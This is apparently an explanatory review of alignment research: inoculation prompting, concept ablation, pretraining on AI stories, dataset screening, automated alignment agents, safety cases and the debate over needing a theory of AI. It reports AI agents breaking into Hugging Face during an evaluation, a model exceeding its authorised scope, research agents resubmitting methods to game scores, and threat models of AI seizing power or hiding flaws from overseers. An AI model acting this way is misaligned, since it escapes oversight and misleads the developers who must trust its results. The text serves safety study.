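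Researchers have since tried to predict which prompts are dangerous. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts revive the behaviour more strongly when they produce internal activations close to those from the inoculation prompt. Comparing activations predicts a prompt's strength better than comparing texts. Developers could use this comparison to choose which prompts to test before release, which is easier than thinking of every risky phrase.

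Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) changed the inoculation method itself in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They suspected that a model needs to see the wanted trait without the unwanted one under ordinary prompts. They took a clean 5% of the examples, gave them varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeated them until they made up 25% of training. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt. In six pairings of a wanted and an unwanted trait, the models showed the unwanted trait less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, though they still showed it on request. On average, they also kept more of the wanted trait.

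A learned label that users can't reproduce by typing can replace the instruction. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), this worked for cheating on programming tests but failed for agreement with wrong answers and for insults. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied a similar label in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. On questions like those used in training, the rate of misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt contained the ordinary word "quarantine", and to 0.38 with "sandbox". Companies often test models in sandboxes, so a cue like this could distort the tests.

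### Blocking a concept inside the network

If emergent misalignment arises because fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character's direction in the model's activations, blocking that direction during training should prevent the side effect. This is concept ablation. Let v now be the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. During fine-tuning, the activations a in a chosen layer become

a − (a · v) v

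Removing the unwanted direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The part along that direction no longer affects what follows, so strengthening it can't lower the loss, and training has to fit the examples in some other way. Developers stop removing the direction once training is over. Helena Casademunt and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method greatly reduced emergent misalignment without changing the training data.

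Runjin Chen and colleagues did the reverse with persona vectors, adding the unwanted direction during training and removing it afterwards. This also limited the side effect. As with inoculation, supplying the direction from outside means that training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. Someone who knew only that a direction causes misalignment would probably have expected adding it and removing it to have opposite effects. Researchers need to know the right direction in advance to use either method, so both are most useful against side effects that have already been studied.

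### Pretraining on stories about AI

The persona selection model predicts that stories about well-behaved AIs will improve an assistant's behaviour. By the same reasoning, stories about dangerous AIs should worsen it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each.

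They varied only the text about AI. One model got the ordinary data. For another, they removed most documents that discuss AI. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose either well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The researchers had written the synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held back another 1,503 on which no documents were based. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

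| Change to the data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The forecast for good stories was right on both sets of questions, and the effect was large. The forecast for bad stories was right only where the documents matched the questions, and only before fine-tuning. After all four models were fine-tuned in the same way, the one trained on extra stories about bad AIs chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the opposite result would also have been easy to explain.

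The benefit of the good stories lasted through fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fine-tuned model that had been trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Developers can use this without retraining from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the stories only in the last 1% of base-model training, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, close to the 13.2% for stories throughout. Average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by 2–4 percentage points.

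A choice between two written options is a weak test of what an AI agent will do over a long task. Each version of the model was trained only once, because a run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. The stories also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, although one might expect a better starting character to help. So the persona explanation correctly predicted the direction of the main result, but it didn't reliably predict how the effect would combine with later training.

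### Screening datasets

Instead of adding good data, a developer can use a forecast to remove bad data. Persona vectors can serve as such a filter. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate datasets for fine-tuning, 10 of which would make the model behave harmfully. A predictor flags 8 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
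| Harmless | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

If the developer drops every flagged dataset, the harmful share falls from 10% to 2.7% (2 of the remaining 74). The developer also loses 18 good datasets, more than two for each harmful one removed.

This is worthwhile if data are plentiful and a bad dataset does limited damage. The predictor is even more useful for deciding which datasets to inspect. Someone who reads only the flagged datasets will find 8 of the 10 bad ones with about a quarter of the work of reading them all, and can put back the 18 good ones that were flagged.

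The filter is a poor basis for declaring the remaining data safe. If the developer picks 10 of the 74 at random, the chance of including at least one of the bad ones is about 25%. That is much lower than the 67% chance without screening, but still too high when the failure would be serious. Reducing the share of harmful data may also reduce the damage by a smaller proportion. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, cutting the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 25.0% to 22.3% when the prompt resembled the code examples. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. On ordinary questions, the rate stayed below 0.4% for every mixture up to 90%, so a developer using a standard test would have seen no reason to filter.

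The developer could also keep the flagged datasets and add an inoculation prompt to them. That would save the 18 good ones, since Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the intended tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. The 2 bad datasets that the predictor missed would then matter most. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mislabelled examples, treating harmful ones as clean brought back much of the unwanted behaviour, while inoculating clean ones made little difference. A developer who uses the predictor this way should therefore set it to flag more datasets, even if most of the extra ones are harmless.

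All these figures assume the predictor will catch 8 in 10 harmful datasets in future. Data with hidden effects, like the 90 facts about Hitler or the numbers from an owl-loving teacher model, could lower that share without any sign in the developer's records.

### Letting AI systems search for a remedy

When training runs are short, a developer can try many remedies and keep what works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 do this for ten failures, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score with the others before trying again.

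The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a perfect score is 1, a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks for the same failure. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had to improve on all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

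This search still relies on the prediction that methods which do well on these benchmarks will also work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested that in three ways. First, they hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Second, they applied whichever leading method scored best on the hidden benchmark to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. Third, they ran simulated conversations that were designed to provoke the failure and had played no part in choosing the method, and the trained models did better in almost every case. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, which supports using several different measures of the same failure.

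Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any result, and a monitor checked the description against the code. Even so, the researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. Luck can inflate the top score even without cheating. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error whose standard deviation was 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. The hidden benchmark and the conversations are therefore better evidence than the agents' own top scores.

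The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in every case, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. In a trial on flattery, removing the initial literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from one run. The agents seem to have used earlier results to decide where to look, much as human researchers do.

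In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, gave an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This score is weaker evidence than the tests on hidden benchmarks, because the simulated conversations that produced it had also guided the search.

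The approach requires a measure of the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check, and that automated work on these could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then trust a model they shouldn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. They propose training a forecaster to predict new or rare failures from a model's training set-up and failures in earlier versions, so that someone can build a test for each failure before it does harm.

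### Deciding whether a run should continue

The largest training runs take too long to repeat 150 times, so developers need grounds for starting or continuing one. Other industries where failures can kill people use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers making a safety case for training would have to argue that continuing the run is acceptably safe, before anyone knows what the finished model will be like.

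Tests of the current checkpoint can supply part of the argument. Suppose the argument holds only if the model tries to break out of its test environment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If no attempt occurs in n independent tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so it needs about 30,000 tests without an attempt. These tests don't cover the checkpoint a week later, so the developer also needs either a forecast that further RL won't raise the rate much or protections that would contain the model if it did.

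OpenAI has relied heavily on protections that can limit the harm from behaviour nobody predicted. It paused some training of its frontier models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and held back some larger RL runs for longer. The changes it made during the pause included isolation, network controls and more monitoring. It also strengthened its alignment training, a measure that does depend on how well the training generalises. On August 28 it restarted a large run under new safety and security requirements.

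OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff could use the model. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because OpenAI ran these tests on a model it had already trained, the results came too late to inform the choice of data and rewards for that run.

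## Whether partial predictions are enough without a theory

OpenAI could still shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after its internal tests went badly, because it had not yet released the model. Some researchers expect future AI systems whose first serious failure would be impossible to correct. They argue that developers need a theory of how such a system works to justify building it, and that partial predictions aren't enough, however accurate they have been. Others think that small steps and repeated correction could be enough.

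### The argument for needing a theory

Soares gives a detailed version of the argument in his 2023 essay on AI as a science. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures of advanced AI can't be undone.
2. The situation in which such a failure would happen differs from every test.
3. Measured regularities are reliable only in the range where researchers measured them.
4. So no record of successful predictions justifies the step into that situation.

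Soares is concerned with failures of an AI that can do science and develop technology by itself, and could use this ability to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If such a system turned against people, nobody would be able to retrain it.

He illustrates the difference between tests and reality with Bob, whom a country is considering as its dictator. The country could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament. Bob's good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because he never had the option of using the army there.

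Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI would seize power if it had a real opportunity, and that an AI of this kind would pass every test. A trustworthy AI would pass every test too, so the probability stays at 10% no matter how many tests the AI passes. But if the untrustworthy kind failed 1% of tests, 300 independent passes would lower the probability to about 0.5%. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether tests can distinguish the two kinds at all.

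Soares uses Newtonian mechanics to illustrate the limits of measured regularities. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by only about one part in two billion at the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 8 kilometres per second. At 90% of the speed of light, the formula gives less than a third of the true value. Before Einstein, the only signs of a problem with Newtonian mechanics were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

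This example also counts against relying on a theory, because Newtonian mechanics was a far better theory than anybody has for neural networks. Soares accepts this, and expects that a new theory of AI minds would also have to work on the first critical try and that such theories often don't. His argument therefore shows at most that a theory is necessary. A theory could still help by identifying which features of a test must match the real situation, such as whether the system believes its opportunity is real.

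Soares adds that without a theory, regulators have no sound way to weigh safety claims, such as one company's report that its AI can't yet deceive people and another's that its AI acts submissively. He would have more confidence if several teams had competing models of how AI systems think and had shown their understanding, for example by predicting strange failures. Predicting ungrokking from circuit efficiency, a partial theory, is a small success of this kind. But Soares expects a deeper understanding to make AI more capable before it makes AI safe, so he would rather stop development entirely than pause it for alignment research.

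### Small steps and near-equal overseers

Christiano's proposal to advance in small steps, with overseers nearly as capable as the systems they train, is also a reply to this argument. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky tend to assume that an AI is much smarter than whoever oversees its training. He also hopes for "amplification", which breaks hard tasks into easier ones so that the overseer is smarter than the system in training, but he doesn't think his reply depends on it.

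Small steps make each prediction easier, but errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps had an independent 1% chance of introducing a hidden flaw that later overseers pass on, the chance of avoiding such flaws altogether would be about 82%. Finding and repairing flaws between steps would improve those odds, and an overseer that deliberately hid flaws would worsen them. Opportunities can also grow a lot when ability barely changes, as when Bob goes from running the town to commanding the army without becoming any cleverer.

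There is also reason to expect abilities to carry over to new situations better than goals do. If a model has learned a false shortcut for logarithms, its code will eventually fail, and it can look for the mistake. A model that has learned to make people dependent on it gets no such feedback, and its goals may give it no reason to change. A long record of models staying competent in new situations is therefore weak evidence that their goals will stay the same.

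The argument would be weaker if any of its premises turned out to be doubtful, and researchers could look for evidence on each.

The claim that some failures can't be undone would be weaker if developers showed that they could regain control of a capable system that resists, including any copies it has made elsewhere. It would also be weaker if several systems of similar ability reliably exposed one another's attempts to take power. But success with today's systems would be limited evidence about much more capable ones, which might also cooperate with one another against people.

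Real opportunities to misbehave when the stakes are limited can provide evidence on whether tests miss the dangerous situation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they revealed a dangerous tendency while people could still stop them. Researchers can also train models to hide a flaw and measure how often staged opportunities expose it. The measured rate could then replace the 1% assumed in the calculation above. The premise that tests miss the dangerous situation would be much less convincing if this rate stayed well above zero as models became more capable, and more convincing if it fell towards zero.

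Researchers could test the claim about measured regularities by forecasting each new generation of models from much older ones. If the errors were no larger after skipping two or three generations than after skipping none, that would be a reason to trust longer extrapolations. Results on transfer from small models to large ones are mixed, so they don't yet justify that trust.

Even someone who accepts all three premises can question how much theory the conclusion requires. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that developers may be able to rely on a network's high-level properties without understanding its algorithms in detail. Rewriting a network as an efficient program would require knowing its algorithms, but a theory of the high-level properties might be enough to ensure that it generalises well. This would still require a theory, though a much more modest one. *Giving AIs safe motivations*,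 which breaks the control of an AI's motivations into four steps, also expects the first three to require significant scientific progress. Its author hopes that AI systems will speed up that progress, which would again require people to trust the earlier systems.

### What engineers knew before thermodynamics

People have often made useful things before they had a theory of them, as livestock breeders did. In the comments on Soares's essay, one critic points to the Wright brothers, who found much of the published data on flight unreliable and collected their own. The critic says they solved steering once their gliders flew well enough for them to work on it. A defender of Soares replies that machine learning is more like ancient cooking and medicine, because practitioners have some useful rules but can't explain or predict how particular systems work.

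Steam engines are a better test because they killed many people. Leveson (1994), in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, compared them with software in dangerous machines. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, uses steam engines to argue for a theory of deep learning. He starts with a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves and pressure tests. It also asked for research into what would happen as pressures and temperatures kept rising. Hoogland compares the valves to guardrails on AI models and the pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He thinks AI now needs a counterpart to thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work that followed.

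Engineers could predict a good deal without that theory. In Cornwall, where steam engines pumped water out of mines, a monthly report published each engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot per bushel of coal. Between 1810 and 1840, competition and shared records helped raise the duty from about 20 million to 90 million. Much of the gain came from using steam at higher pressure and letting it expand fully. The engineers could reliably predict that these changes would raise the duty, and they had records of how large past gains had been, but they didn't know how high the duty could go.

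That was the question the French engineer Sadi Carnot took up in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. He wrote that attempts to improve steam engines were still "directed almost by chance". A complete theory, he thought, would make known beforehand all the effects of heat acting in a given way on any body. As Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, explains, Carnot's achievement was a very general theory of the efficiency of heat engines. In its later form, the limit is

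highest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side / temperature of the hot side)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 180 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, this gives 1 − 313/453, or about 31%. The result applies to every heat engine, including kinds that nobody has built, which is the sort of reach that Soares wants from a theory of AI.

But this limit doesn't tell anyone when a boiler will burst. For that, an engineer needs the stress in the metal, which for a thin cylindrical boiler is roughly

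stress = pressure × diameter / (2 × wall thickness)

A boiler 1,500 millimetres across, with a wall 10 millimetres thick and a pressure of 1 newton per square millimetre (about ten times atmospheric pressure), has a stress of 75 newtons per square millimetre in its wall. The formula for this stress comes from balancing forces. It doesn't involve thermodynamics, and it leaves out rust, bad rivets and careless operators. According to a history quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), an explosion at Greenwich in 1803 happened because the boy trained to run the engine had gone to catch eels and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

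Boilers kept exploding long after Carnot. When the steamship Sultana exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, at least 1,500 people died, according to estimates in Budimir (2025), *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*. In 1880, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881). Those figures came from an insurance company that inspected boilers. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) had published similar records for a British inspection company so that others could learn from them. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes progress in boiler safety as largely empirical for many decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents. It attributes the high early rate of explosions to people building high-pressure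 boilers before they understood them well. Catastrophic boiler explosions are now extremely rare.

The history supports Hoogland's claim that raising pressures without enough understanding kills people, but it doesn't show that thermodynamics made boilers safe. Much of the improvement in safety came from better materials, valves, tests and inspections, and the relevant theory was mostly about the strength of metal. The people who made these improvements could also learn from hundreds of explosions, because each one left other engineers alive to study it. AI developers can use the same approach for failures that leave them able to try again. The history provides no evidence about failures that don't, so it can't settle the dispute with Soares.

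### Singular learning theory

Hoogland proposes singular learning theory as the theory for deep learning. The earlier score that balances a solution's loss against its complexity, λ, comes from this theory. Its main idea is that many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. If a neuron always outputs zero, for example, the weights that multiply its output can take any value without changing what the network does. Solutions with more freedom of this kind take up more of the space of possible weights and count as simpler in the theory.

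The complexity λ, also called the learning coefficient, describes how quickly this space shrinks as one demands a lower loss. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^λ

Suppose two networks each have a single weight w, and the loss is w² in the first and w⁴ in the second. To keep the loss within ε = 0.0001, w must stay between −0.01 and 0.01 in the first network and between −0.1 and 0.1 in the second. Their λ values are 1/2 and 1/4, so the second solution is simpler.

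For an ideal Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the expected extra loss on new examples from the training source is about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. Classical theory used half the number of weights in place of λ. With a billion weights and a billion examples, the classical figure is 0.5, but if λ is only a million, the extra loss is 0.001. This helps explain why very large networks can generalise well to new examples from the training source, but the result doesn't cover examples from other sources.

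Researchers have also used the theory to predict what happens when the training data change slightly. Suppose a developer adds an extra copy of example i and wants to know how the loss on example j will change. To a first approximation,

change in loss on j = −(covariance of the losses on i and j)

where one measures the covariance by letting the weights vary a little around their trained values. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, more training on i should also reduce the loss on j. A covariance of 0.02 predicts a reduction of about 0.02. Hoogland reports that he and his colleagues tested such predictions by retraining models on altered datasets, and he believes that the method performs at least as well as any other. If so, this is a useful partial prediction with a theory behind it, although it requires a model trained on the original data.

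Hoogland hopes that a more detailed approximation will extend this to situations very different from training, and says that "maybe we're lucky". One reason to doubt this is that enough extra data can make an accurate, complex solution overtake a crude, simple one, as in the earlier example. Measurements around the crude solution cover only its immediate surroundings, so they could easily miss the switch. A sudden change in a model's goals might be just as hard to detect with local measurements.

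*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether the learning coefficient can predict changes in a model's honesty. It also describes most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures as stories told after the fact. AISI supports theoretical work because it thinks developers otherwise rely on trial and error. But some of the guarantees it discusses cover only most cases. A system guaranteed to err in at most one action in a million could still make ten errors in ten million actions. That would be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for irreversible errors.

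### A proof that some mistakes are hard to predict

Theory can also show that a prediction can't be made. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) ask in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* whether a user can predict how many mistakes a model will make when it answers a restricted request. They treat writing an answer as a series of predictions about whether each candidate token belongs in the safe answer. A mistake bound is the largest number of these predictions that a learner can get wrong.

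The best possible bound is the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe answers. Suppose there are four safe answers, one for each combination of replies to two yes-or-no questions. An adversary can tell the learner that it was wrong both times, and one of the four answers will still fit, so the dimension is 2. For large sets, other researchers had already proved that no fast method can always estimate the dimension to within a constant factor. "Fast" here means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

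Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users can't predict the number of mistakes, and that attackers face the same difficulty. Their result depends on several assumptions:

- The user can influence the model only through prompts.
- The user doesn't have full access to the safe answers, but can check whether a given token belongs to one.
- The model is able to produce the safe answer, because its developers trained it to.
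- The randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This unproven conjecture holds that certain logic problems require exponentially growing time, even for methods that make random choices.

A developer is usually in a better position than this user, because they have the weights and the training data and can write down examples of safe answers. The proof also concerns the hardest sets of answers, and the sets that arise in practice may be easier. Even for hard sets, an ideal learner makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of safe answers, so with 1,000 answers it makes at most 9.

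The result also doesn't rule out measuring how often a model misbehaves or forecasting how training will change that rate. If 20 of 1,000 sampled answers to one kind of request are unsafe, the developer can estimate a rate of about 2% for such requests, with a margin of roughly 1 percentage point. Attackers can try prompts until one works without knowing any mistake bound, so the benefit for safety may be small. The result also gives little support to Soares's argument, because where the obstacle is computing time, a better theory of neural networks wouldn't remove it.

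### Decisions that developers can and can't reverse

The case for requiring a theory is much weaker when developers can reverse a decision. If a company fine-tunes an isolated model on the wrong dataset, it can start again from the previous checkpoint. A forecast that is right 70% of the time is useful in this situation, because a mistake wastes some computing time but produces a measurement that improves the next forecast.

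Other decisions are only partly reversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't undo harm to people who have already used it, and it can't recall weights that others have downloaded. Even a training run may be harder to reverse than it seems if the model can act outside the company's systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Isolation and network controls therefore help keep training reversible.

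For irreversible decisions, a small error in a forecast can matter more than the whole expected benefit. If a failure would be 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, going ahead makes sense only when the chance of failure is below about 0.1%. Around 3,000 independent tests without a failure could establish such a rate with 95% confidence, but only if the system behaves in the tests as it would with a real opportunity. Whether it does is disputed, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

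Developers can sometimes avoid depending on that premise by attempting less ambitious tasks. Soares himself recommends choosing the most limited task that would achieve something important, since an incomplete theory can be enough for a limited task, as Newtonian mechanics is for putting a satellite into orbit. An AI that designs a drug for people to check and test needs much less freedom than one that runs laboratories by itself, so it will more often face situations like those in which developers have already measured its behaviour.
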